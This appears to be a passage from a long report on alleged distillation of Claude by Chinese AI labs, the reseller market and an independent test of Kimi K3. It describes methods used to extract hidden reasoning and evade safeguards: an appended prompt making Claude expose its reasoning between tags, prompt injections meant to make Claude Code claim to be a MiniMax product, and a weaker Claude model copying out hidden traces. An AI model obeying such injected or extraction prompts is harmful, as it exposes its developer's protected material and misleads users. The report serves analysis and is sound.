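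Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that the three laboratories Anthropic named are all short of data, because they are independent and struggle to obtain good material for uses such as coding. That explanation was more convincing in February than in September, when Anthropic also accused Alibaba and Xiaomi, both very large companies. A shortage of computing power may matter as much, since a company that can't buy enough chips can still buy text generated on another company's chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing than MiniMax and another Chinese laboratory, Zhipu AI, combined.

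### MiniMax

Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign in progress, before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax targeted agentic coding and orchestration, the coordination of several tools or agents. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic also checked the timing of the campaign against MiniMax's public product roadmap.

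The quick switch suggests that MiniMax built its collection software to make changing the teacher model easy. The switch is weaker evidence of copying, because ordinary developers also rush to a new model on the day it comes out. The roadmap is stronger evidence, but outsiders cannot repeat the comparison because Anthropic named neither the MiniMax model nor the new Claude model.

MiniMax's thirteen million exchanges make up a much smaller number of sessions, because an exchange is one request with its reply, and an agent makes a new request after every tool call. If a typical session had 40 steps, MiniMax collected about 325,000 sessions. That is still a large dataset. Lambert says a fine-tuning set usually has around a million prompts.

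The number of tokens is even less certain. Lambert assumes in Interconnects that each exchange used 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which would put MiniMax's share at 130 to 325 billion. He compares the total for all the campaigns with the 20 billion tokens in the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, and considers a tenfold increase in such a set reasonable. But an agent's request usually repeats the whole session so far, so most of those tokens may be copies of earlier ones. If each reply added only 500 new tokens, MiniMax would have collected 6.5 billion tokens worth training on, still more than the 4.3 billion DeepSeek used to fine-tune its six student models.

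The joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI says that for its M2 model, MiniMax took reasoning traces, software engineering skills, and material for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from Claude and Gemini models in late 2025. The agencies' list of source models has some of the same problems as their list for DeepSeek. It includes Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, a month after MiniMax released M2, so Gemini 3 Pro could have contributed only to later versions such as M2.1. It also includes Claude Code, which is a coding program that runs Claude models, not a model itself.

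According to the agencies, MiniMax also used Claude Code for its own software development and tried to trick it into identifying as a MiniMax product through prompt injections, which are pieces of text slipped into a model's input to override its instructions. The agencies give no motive. One plausible motive is that a student model trained on transcripts in which Claude calls itself a MiniMax model would be less likely to call itself Claude.

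MiniMax's models were strong at the skill it allegedly copied. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source software, M2.5 scored 80.2% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.5*. Either copying or reinforcement learning could explain such a small gap. Reinforcement learning suits this test because each project comes with its own checks.

In September Anthropic added that MiniMax had set up its own reseller through a shell company with no obvious link to its parent. The service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but to no Chinese models, including MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax built it to collect customers' conversations with US models for training. But MiniMax may have built it to make money, and may have left out its own models to hide its ownership. Anthropic published no count of exchanges collected this way.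 MiniMax does not appear to have replied publicly to any of these accusations.

### Moonshot before Kimi K3

Moonshot's campaign covered a wider range of skills. Besides coding and tool use, Anthropic lists data analysis, computer vision and computer use, in which an agent operates a screen as a person would. Moonshot used hundreds of fraudulent accounts of different types, which made them harder to recognise as one operation. Anthropic says request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Later, Moonshot focused on trying to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

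Moonshot also had its own methods for teaching agents. Its paper *Kimi K2* describes a large-scale pipeline for synthesising agent data and a stage of reinforcement learning in real and synthetic environments. This doesn't show where the data came from, since such a pipeline can use any capable model to write transcripts. Moonshot did not disclose its training data or methods for the next major version, K2.5, according to *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce*.

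Users soon noticed that K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude. Moonshot's staff responded in a Reddit question session in January 2026, before Anthropic's accusation. According to *Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 is 'open,' 595GB, and built for agent swarms*, they said this happened when the system prompt was empty. They said they had given newer coding text from the internet extra weight in pre-training, and that this text seemed more strongly associated with the word "Claude". They also argued that K2.5 beat Claude on many benchmarks.

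The first argument is reasonable, because programmers write about Claude constantly. The second proves little, because a student model can outperform its teacher on particular tests. Lambert instead suggests that Chinese models call themselves Claude because laboratories fine-tuned them on reasoning obtained by getting around the limits of Claude's API. The name alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, as is also the case with models that call themselves ChatGPT.

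### Kimi customers who received Claude's answers

In the September report, under case number GTG-16002, Anthropic alleges that Moonshot silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and displayed the replies as Kimi's. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests, most of them to Opus, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Spread evenly, that is fewer than six requests per account per day, which would look like light personal use.

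Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges. Anthropic says Moonshot extracted Claude's hidden reasoning from them to train its own models, using the same method with saved thinking signatures that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek. Moonshot also extracted reasoning from data it had gathered in other ways. Anthropic counted over 23 million exchanges from Moonshot between May and July 2026, nearly seven times its February figure. The 300,000 forwarded requests would be just over 1% of that total, although Moonshot may have forwarded others outside those ten days.

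Moonshot would probably have lost money on many requests by serving a rival's model to its own customers. In early 2026 it charged $3 per million output tokens for K2.5, while Claude Opus 4.6 had a list price of $25, though resold accounts can be much cheaper. The data may have made up for the loss. Customers supplied real tasks and code, and they complained when an answer failed. Lambert says laboratories find these prompts the hardest to get.

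Much of the risk fell on Moonshot's customers. One engineer building an internal system for a large Chinese state-owned company shared the private code and working login credentials of several Chinese companies with what the engineer believed was Kimi. Moonshot passed them to an American competitor. Another user uploaded surveillance footage. Anthropic says it does not know whether Moonshot told its customers that it was forwarding their data.

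林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, points out that answering with Claude and training on Claude are two different kinds of dependence. Forwarding requests to Claude affects what customers think of Kimi and could distort tests run through Moonshot's own service, but it cannot affect a copy of the weights running on another company's servers. How much Moonshot's service relied on Claude depends on the share of requests it forwarded, which Anthropic did not estimate.

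Moonshot declined Bloomberg's request for comment on the case, according to 林. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry rejected the US government's wider accusations of industrial-scale distillation as having no basis in fact or law.

### Did Claude Fable 5 train Kimi K3?

Moonshot launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in mid-July 2026. A week later Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model. He wrote that Moonshot had developed a special platform for large-scale distillation (The News International, *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable*, 2026). He presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs had gone into K3 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*,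 2026). China responded that its AI sector had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026).

Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July. He called this "Guinness World Record stuff", as quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026).

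Xian's dates rule out Fable 5 as a source for pre-training, which takes months, but not for fine-tuning, which comes near the end and can be quick. DeepSeek reported only 5,000 chip-hours for V3's entire post-training, a few hours' work for a large cluster. But there was little time for the long reinforcement learning, filtering and testing that a modern reasoning model then goes through. Lambert concludes that Fable 5 probably had no impact on K3. It is still possible that a small amount of Fable 5 data was added late.

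In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI nevertheless repeated the claim in stronger terms, writing that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3, and GPT-4o data to train K2. They did not say how much data Moonshot obtained, when it did so, or how they traced the data to either model.

Their list of Moonshot's teachers has 18 entries and shows signs of haste. It counts one Google model twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and as Nano Banana, its nickname. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a licence that allows this use. The list skips every Opus model between Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and Fable 5, although Anthropic says Moonshot sent most of its forwarded requests to Opus. Those Opus models came out early enough to have contributed much more to K3 than Fable 5.

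### An independent test of Kimi K3

Researchers outside the dispute have tested K3 for signs of distillation from Opus. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) recovered the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 by getting a weaker Claude model to copy it out. They then tested whether a small piece of that reasoning would make other models behave more like Claude.

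They used 30 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, half of them in science and mathematics. For each question, they started K3's reasoning with the first 1% of Opus's trace. In several published examples this was five tokens, such as "The question asks about a". K3 then wrote the rest of its reasoning and its whole answer freely. The researchers ran K3 on servers belonging to another company, Fireworks, so Moonshot could not have forwarded these questions to Claude.

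To measure similarity, they compared each answer with the first 100 tokens of Opus's answer to the same question and scored the overlap in single tokens, pairs and triples. They drew batches of 1, 10, 50 and 100 answers, kept the closest match from each batch and averaged the scores. As a control, they ran the same procedure on Inkling, an open-weight model from the US company Thinking Machines. They also had K3 and Inkling supply fragments to each other, to test whether a fragment from any other model would have this effect. In those rows, the score measures similarity to the model that supplied the fragment.

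| Model tested | Source of fragment | Questions | Overlap without fragment | Overlap with fragment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Opus 4.8 | Science and maths | 0.160 | 0.305 |
| Kimi K3 | Opus 4.8 | Other | 0.203 | 0.289 |
| Inkling | Opus 4.8 | Science and maths | 0.205 | 0.217 |
| Inkling | Opus 4.8 | Other | 0.239 | 0.241 |
| Kimi K3 | Inkling | Science and maths | 0.337 | 0.359 |
| Kimi K3 | Inkling | Other | 0.263 | 0.272 |
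| Inkling | Kimi K3 | Science and maths | 0.411 | 0.414 |
| Inkling | Kimi K3 | Other | 0.306 | 0.320 |

The Opus fragment raised K3's similarity to Opus on 29 of the 30 questions. After correction for eight comparisons, only the two rows that pair K3 with Opus remain statistically significant. Without the fragment, K3's answers resembled Opus's slightly less than Inkling's did, so a simple comparison of writing styles would have missed the effect.

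Panfilov and colleagues also measured how likely each model was to produce the next 16 tokens of Opus's answer word for word, given Opus's complete reasoning. K3 would need about 100,000 attempts, which corresponds to an average probability of about 49% for each correct token. GLM-5.2, a model from Zhipu, would need about ten million. Inkling and DeepSeek-V4-Flash would need more than 10¹⁴, which corresponds to about 13% per token. None of the models could reproduce Opus's reasoning itself from the question alone. Even K3 would need around ten billion attempts to produce 16 tokens of it, so the researchers found no sign that it had memorised the traces.

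The researchers also compared the style of the models' reasoning. Six open-weight models each solved 90 mathematics and programming problems four times, with and without a four-word fragment. The researchers trained a classifier to tell two sets of traces apart and reported its AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for perfect separation. With the Opus fragment, the AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.94 between GLM-5.2 and Opus, and from 0.99 to 0.97 between K3 and Opus, so both models' reasoning still read very little like Opus's.

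The likeness was clearer when the researchers compared the 40 most characteristic words and phrases in each set of traces. Without a fragment, K3's and GLM-5.2's lists shared no entries with Opus's. With one, K3's list shared 12 and GLM-5.2's shared 15, including variants of "hmm let me reconsider". DeepSeek-V3.1 and Inkling showed no comparable change, and a fragment of a model's own earlier reasoning had almost no effect. For GLM-5.2, a single word was enough, which suggests that the fragment cues something the model has already learned.

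K3 resembled another US model besides Claude, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It shared 12 characteristic phrases with Sol before anyone gave it a fragment. Using only its own reasoning, it could also reproduce 16 tokens of Sol's answers to competition mathematics problems within about a hundred attempts. No other model in the test did this within a hundred million attempts.

### Other explanations for the likeness

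The researchers say their results cannot establish distillation. They had only a small set of problems, their copies of Claude's reasoning may contain errors, and they could not fully control how other companies' servers ran the models.

Part of the effect may simply be a change of register. K3 normally reasons in clipped notes ("We need derive coordinates"), while Opus writes full sentences, so an opening in full sentences could lead K3 to continue that way. A fragment from Moonshot's older K2.5 changed K3's reasoning almost as much as the Opus fragment did, and even brought out some of Opus's characteristic phrases. K3 seems to have a second way of reasoning, with some of Claude's habits, that more than one kind of opening can trigger, but how it acquired this is harder to determine.

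Public transcripts are one possible source. In a non-exhaustive search, Panfilov and colleagues found 6,708 agent sessions by Claude, GPT and Gemini models on GitHub and Hugging Face. Anyone who crawls those sites collects a good deal of Claude's visible writing. Other laboratories also crawl the web, and their models reacted much less. But Moonshot said it gave recent coding text extra weight when training K2.5, and if it did the same for K3, that could explain some of the difference.

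Public text explains K3's response to Claude's reasoning less well. In those sessions Claude's answers appear in plain text but its reasoning is encrypted, so a crawler would seldom find the two together. K3 changed its answer when given the opening of Claude's reasoning, which is easier to explain if K3's training data contained both the reasoning and the answers. Such data could have come from the exchanges that Anthropic says Moonshot saved and decoded, a dataset bought from someone else, or text from an open-weight model that had itself learned from Claude.

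The control model, Inkling, makes an indirect route to K3 somewhat less likely, though one model is a small sample. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines began Inkling's fine-tuning with synthetic data from Kimi K2.5. If K2.5 had learned from Claude, Inkling probably picked up some of Claude's style second-hand, yet the fragment hardly affected its answers.

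A lack of reaction does not rule out copying either. DeepSeek-V3.1 barely reacted, although the US agencies say DeepSeek distilled several Claude models for its V3 family. Either DeepSeek took less than the agencies claim, or a test built on Opus 4.8 misses copying from older versions of Claude. The test makes Anthropic's account of Moonshot and Opus more believable, but it provides no evidence either way on the government's claim about Fable 5, because the researchers could not get weaker Claude models to read Fable 5's reasoning.

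## Alibaba and the largest reported campaign

Between May and July 2026, Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges with Claude that it attributes to Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company that makes the Qwen models. Anthropic calls this the largest distillation attack it has measured. Over the same three months it attributed 23 million exchanges to Moonshot.

Anthropic had already accused Alibaba once that year, in a letter to US senators dated 10 June. The letter reported more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. That is about 640,000 a day. This period overlaps with that of the later count by five weeks. Even if all the exchanges in the letter took place after 1 May, more than 122 million exchanges in the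 later count remain for the 56 days from 6 June to the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day. Either Alibaba more than tripled its traffic around the time Anthropic complained to the senators, or Anthropic later recognised older traffic that it had missed.

At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts:

3,000,000 exchanges / 3,500 accounts ≈ 860 exchanges per account per day

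That is one request every 100 seconds, day and night. A programmer who runs a coding agent through a long working day could reach this number, but 3,500 unrelated programmers are much less likely to all do so on the same day. The figures in the June letter give an average of only about 26 exchanges per account per day, perhaps because many of the 25,000 accounts did not last long.

Anthropic describes two main pools of accounts. The first pool had nearly 5,000 accounts, which used residential proxies (home internet connections that disguise where a request comes from), disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so if Anthropic counted by account, part of the 151 million may have come from those companies.

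### From request to training data

Alibaba wanted the reasoning traces of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which Anthropic hides from customers. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's software added the same prompt to each request. The prompt made Claude write out its reasoning in the visible reply, between text tags, before the final answer.

Suppose Claude is asked to find out why a database query is slow. Between the tags, it writes that the query seems to scan the whole table, that an index should prevent this, and that the existing index covers the wrong column. After the closing tag, it gives the corrected code. A short script can then split the reply at the tags and store the request, reasoning and answer separately. In supervised fine-tuning, Qwen receives the request and learns to produce the reasoning and then the answer.

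These traces are probably better training material than the ones Anthropic described in its February report on DeepSeek, because Claude wrote the reasoning before the answer and the reasoning could affect it. In the DeepSeek case, Claude received a finished answer and made up reasoning to fit it. Alibaba's traces may still differ from Claude's hidden reasoning. Customers can switch hidden reasoning off, but Anthropic does not say whether Alibaba did. If it was off, Claude had to solve the problem in the visible text, false starts included. If it was on, Claude had already worked the problem out privately, and the text between the tags would be closer to a tidy write-up.

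The requests concentrated on software engineering, agentic work, tasks that take many steps, and kernel development, which probably means writing the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip.

Anthropic says the transcripts helped to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. This is doubtful for the first Qwen 3.5 models, which Alibaba released in February 2026, the same month that Anthropic released Opus 4.6. The transcripts Anthropic counted date from May onwards, so they could only have helped to train later models in the series. The first Qwen 3.5 models could have been trained on transcripts only if Alibaba had collected some earlier that Anthropic left out of its count.

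Anthropic does not explain how it knows which Qwen versions used the transcripts. It may have learned this from Alibaba's engineers, who also used Claude for their research. An engineer who asks Claude to fix a training script usually has to share the script, including the names of the models and data files.

### Tokens and cost

Anthropic published no token counts for the campaign, so any estimate depends on assumptions. The table uses Lambert's range of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, treats most of those tokens as input, and applies Opus list prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens.

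| Tokens per exchange (input + reply) | Total input | Total replies | Cost at list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,500 + 500 | 1.4 trillion | 76 billion | $9 million |
| 14,000 + 1,000 | 2.1 trillion | 151 billion | $14 million |
| 22,000 + 3,000 | 3.3 trillion | 453 billion | $28 million |

In the middle row, each exchange costs 7 cents for input and 2.5 cents for the reply, so 151 million exchanges cost about $14.3 million. Anthropic charges about a tenth of the normal price for input it has stored from an earlier request, which could lower the total to about $5 million. Resold accounts can be even cheaper.

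Even $28 million is a small sum for a company of Alibaba's size. US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs Silicon Valley laboratories billions of dollars, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. If the largest campaign Anthropic has measured comes to less than $30 million at list price, unpaid usage cannot account for a loss that large, and most of it would have to come from customers who choose cheaper Chinese models.

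If each reply averaged 1,000 tokens, the replies, which are the part worth training on, would total 151 billion tokens. That is 35 times the 4.3 billion that DeepSeek used to fine-tune its six student models. A single peak day would have produced 3 billion tokens.

Academic experiments on distilling reasoning often use about 10,000 examples. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are roughly 15,000 times as many, but this ratio exaggerates the difference because one agent session takes many exchanges. At 40 exchanges per session, Alibaba would have collected about 3.8 million sessions, or 380 times the academic figure.

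With that much material, a laboratory can discard most of it and keep only, for example, the sessions in which the finished code passed its tests. But the benefit does not grow in proportion to the volume, and Alibaba might have learned nearly as much from a tenth of the traffic. Anthropic reports that distillation produced significant gains in its own research from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, though it does not say how many fewer.

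### Claude as a research assistant

Anthropic also alleges that Alibaba used Claude in its own AI research to help build the internal infrastructure on which it develops models, create reinforcement learning environments, and advance work on model architecture.

Most of this is not distillation, and Anthropic introduces it with the words "Beyond distillation". If Claude fixes a bug in Alibaba's training software, the fix goes into the software and no model trains on it. Qwen may still improve as a result, as it would if a human engineer had fixed the bug.

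The reinforcement learning environments are harder to classify. Suppose Claude writes a programming task and the tests that check it. Qwen makes its own attempts and never imitates Claude's text, but Claude's tests determine which attempts earn a reward in training. If Claude graded each attempt directly, Anthropic would count that as distillation, as it did with DeepSeek's grading requests. Having Claude write the tests has much the same effect with far fewer exchanges.

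Anthropic does not say whether the research sessions are part of the 151 million, which it labels "distillation attacks". Huxiu's *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026), a Chinese opinion article whose title calls the founders of China's AI companies politically stupid, argues that Anthropic uses this phrase for three different things: breach of contract, fraud with fake accounts, and the secret forwarding of customers' requests. It suggests that the aim is to get US law to forbid training on model outputs in general.

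The criticism of the label is fair, because a fake account is fraudulent whatever its user asks for, and an Alibaba engineer would break Anthropic's ban on access from China even by asking Claude for a spreadsheet formula. But the criticism does not help Alibaba much against the main allegation. Saving Claude's reasoning and training Qwen on it is distillation by any definition, and the fake accounts make it covert.

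### Z.AI, Xiaomi, SenseTime and StepFun

Zhipu, the maker of the GLM models, calls itself Z.ai outside China. Anthropic says that over ten days in June, Zhipu ran a system for extracting reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8, rotating through 273 fraudulent accounts. Zhipu also sent captured traces back to Claude to be cleaned up for training. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges passing through this cleaning system and more than 3 million from Zhipu overall during the ten days, most of them for cleaning. One trace can pass through Claude several times, so the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much reasoning Zhipu obtained.

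Zhipu also used Claude for work such as judging model outputs, filtering training data and writing tasks with solutions. Before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu targeted hacking skills. Its researchers turned public lists of software vulnerabilities into capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player proves a break-in by retrieving a hidden piece of text. Another US laboratory's best model solved the challenges, and Claude Opus 4.6 mostly graded its answers. Zhipu had first tried Claude Fable but gave up because of that model's safeguards.

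Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars, ran a much smaller campaign of just over 400,000 exchanges in 20 days of March and April. It used more than 1,500 accounts, an average of about 13 exchanges per account per day. Anthropic says Xiaomi saved its own customers' sessions with its MiMo models and replayed them through Claude. Unlike Moonshot and DeepSeek, it did not pass Claude's answers to those customers. It used Claude to judge answers, to write both sides of imaginary conversations between a developer and a model, and to rebuild the software environment of a recorded session.

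Many of the sessions came from developers who had tried a Xiaomi model for free. On 11 March an anonymous model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models. Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK (2026), reported that some people thought it was DeepSeek's next system until Xiaomi was revealed as its developer a week later. Xiaomi released the model as MiMo-V2-Pro and extended its free trial. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi planned the trial to collect material for distillation, because most of the requests to Claude began just as the trial was ending. The timing would also fit an ordinary promotion whose logs Xiaomi only later decided to use. In either case, names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users ended up in requests to Claude.

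SenseTime, best known for facial recognition, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, according to Anthropic. It then used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor the training runs. Anthropic does not say how many exchanges this case involved.

Only the NSA, CISA and FBI claim that StepFun, a Shanghai start-up, distilled four Claude and five GPT models between late 2025 and early 2026 to improve the coding and agent skills of its Step 4 model. All nine models were available by the end of 2025, so this list is consistent with the alleged dates, unlike the lists for DeepSeek and Moonshot. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies' advisory also describes pools of employee accounts with sessions spread evenly across them. Such pools could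 serve a distillation campaign, but engineers who only wanted a coding assistant would share accounts in much the same way.

### Where the company and the government agree

Five laboratories appear in both Anthropic's reports and the joint advisory. Anthropic alone names Xiaomi and SenseTime.

| Laboratory | Anthropic's count | Period in the joint advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million, May–July 2026 | Late 2025 |
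| Moonshot | 23 million, May–July 2026 | Since mid-2025 |
| MiniMax | 13 million, reported February 2026 | Late 2025 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million, 14 days in July 2026 | Since late 2024 |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July 2026 | By mid-2026 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000, 20 days in March and April 2026 | Not named |
| SenseTime | No count | Not named |
| StepFun | Not named | Late 2025 to early 2026 |

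Alibaba's presence on both lists is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the agencies and Anthropic describe different events. The agencies say it distilled several Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025, for skills that included customer service dialogue and creating images and characters. Anthropic's figures begin in April 2026 and concern reasoning and software. Each allegation therefore rests on a single source.

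The accounts match best on Z.AI. According to SecureWorld, the agencies say Z.AI took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' reasoning, and Anthropic also names Opus 4.8. "Billions" is plausible, because the 770,609 exchanges in the cleaning system would contain about 4.1 billion tokens if each carried a trace as long as DeepSeek's average sample. Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities, so the agencies may have got this information from Anthropic. The experiment that gave other models fragments of Opus 4.8's reasoning provides some outside support, since Z.AI's GLM-5.2 took on as many of Claude's habits as Kimi K3 did.

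Anthropic listed the kinds of evidence it had for the February campaigns. In September it again claimed "high confidence" but did not say what connected each campaign to the company it named. The agencies name six companies but publish no supporting records for any of them.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is on neither list. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted that progress would be slower as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Huxiu attributes the company's caution to its long fight over TikTok in the United States.

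### The replies

Alibaba had no comment on the June letter, The Next Web reported. That month, however, it sued the US Defense Department for listing it as a Chinese military company, a label it called baseless. None of the six companies named in the joint advisory responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Xiaomi and SenseTime do not appear to have replied publicly either.

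China's Commerce Ministry has responded on the companies' behalf. In July, after the accusation about Kimi K3, it flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. In September, it rejected the advisory and described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use, Chen and Li (2026) report in the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. But Anthropic and the US agencies object to how the companies got access to the models, and the ministry's reported remarks do not mention the fraudulent accounts.

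## The resale market that supplies access

The laboratories that Anthropic accuses of distillation generally reached Claude through resellers, which Chinese developers call transfer stations (中转站). The resellers pass customers' requests to US models through accounts they control. Many of their customers are programmers, students and academics who have nothing to do with distillation and want a service they can't buy directly.

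### Why buyers need an intermediary

Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, citing national security. In September 2025 it extended the ban to any business more than 50% owned by companies from unsupported regions, wherever that business operates. Customers also need a foreign phone number and payment card. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026), an independent investigation of the market, reports that Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie in April 2026.

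*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's API does not work directly from China, Russia or Iran, and that the company warns it may suspend accounts that use or resell it from unsupported countries. OpenAI's terms also forbid reselling accounts and trading API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software, according to *KeyPooling* (2026). Customers may still build products on the API for their own users, but they may not sell raw access to it.

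Chinese law is a weaker obstacle. It requires AI services to register and pass a security assessment, and most transfer stations skip both. Qian wrote in *How to Use Banned US Models in China* that ChatGPT was the only US model the government had explicitly banned by 2025. In a later article, Qian wrote that the authorities were not especially motivated to keep developers away from US models.

### How a transfer station works

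A customer's software sends each request to the transfer station's server instead of Anthropic's. The station checks that the customer has paid, picks an account from its pool, forwards the request under that account's credentials, returns the reply and records the tokens used. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes the same sequence for API routers, including legitimate ones. Legitimate routers such as OpenRouter have agreements with the model companies and disclose where they send requests, while transfer stations exist to get around the companies' restrictions.

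According to Anthropic, the stations open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen credit cards, and use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. Qian lists some milder sources, including free trial credit, other people's unused allowances, education discounts and flat-rate subscriptions shared among several customers. Sharing a subscription saves money because heavy use costs far less on a flat monthly plan than at the price per token. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese AI companies do this too, buying premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers. Qian writes that it is hard to verify how much of the supply depends on stolen cards.

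Few businesses run the whole chain. Some sell accounts, others sell phone numbers or payment cards, the stations combine these into a service, and small shops buy access wholesale and resell it to individuals. If Anthropic closes a station's accounts, the station can buy more from the same merchants, and Qian says a replacement can be running within hours. Stations also have little reason to turn a laboratory away. Wildeford and Bearman point out in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that stations earn money per access, so a large distillation campaign is good business.

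### Prices and ordinary customers

Stations usually charge 1 yuan, about 14 US cents, for tokens officially priced at a dollar. Qian puts the usual discount at 70 to 90%. Okta, a US company that sells login software, found an English-language service that charged 5 to 15% of the official price and had 881 registered users.

At 10% of the list price, a million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.6 cost $2.50, less than the $3 that Moonshot charged for its own K2.5 in early 2026. A Chinese programmer could therefore get the stronger American model for less than a domestic one. Laboratories could use the same discount, which would cut the cost of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges from about $14 million, the middle estimate given earlier, to about $1.4 million.

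In WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*, academics and engineers at several Chinese technology companies said they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code. Zhang and colleagues, at the German research centre CISPA, found 17 unofficial services in the code behind 187 research papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. They do not consider using these services misconduct in itself, because researchers face high prices and regional blocks, but they worry that neither the researchers nor their readers can tell which model produced the results.

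Nobody has a reliable figure for the size of the market. Markovic's article for Help Net Security (2026) gives the number of relay servers for users in China as 80,000 in its headline but "over 10,800" in its summary. In one Beijing office building, six of the roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude and other models, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. Most customers in China pay through Alipay or WeChat. Cryptocurrency also supports the market, according to *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) by Chainalysis, though the company sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency.

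A related practice harms Chinese AI companies too. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang et al., 2026) examined 513 open-source projects that turn free access to AI products into an API for other software. Developers created 93% of them in 2026. Just over half use the websites of DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen or ChatGPT, so DeepSeek and Alibaba are also supplying computing power to these projects for free. Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could read, 58 forbid at least one of the methods involved.

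### When the model is not the one advertised

Customers cannot see which model a station uses. Zhang and colleagues tested three of the 17 services in their study by fingerprinting, a method that asks a fixed set of questions and matches the answers against a database of known models. They checked eight models on each service, and 11 of the 24 results pointed to a different model from the one advertised. On two services, the model sold as "GPT-5" most resembled a small open-weight model from Zhipu. In a controlled test, the method wrongly flagged services that supplied the advertised model 3% of the time, a rate that would produce fewer than one false mismatch in 24 results on average.

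Cost-cutting doesn't explain all of these mismatches, because in four cases the customer seemed to get a newer or larger model than the one ordered. Even a correct fingerprint doesn't guarantee quality. All three services passed the fingerprint test for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model scored about 37% on a medical exam through them, compared with 84% through Google's own API.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, ran a similar comparison in autumn 2026 on 20 services selling GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Answers to factual questions differed from the official model's at seven of the ten cheap services and at two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few services, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. Five services also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for the same request.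 At one of them, Wu and colleagues could confirm from the account balance that the customer paid for the extra tokens. They tested only services with an English interface that took credit cards or PayPal, so the results may not hold for stations that serve mainly Chinese customers.

### What one account or one platform can show

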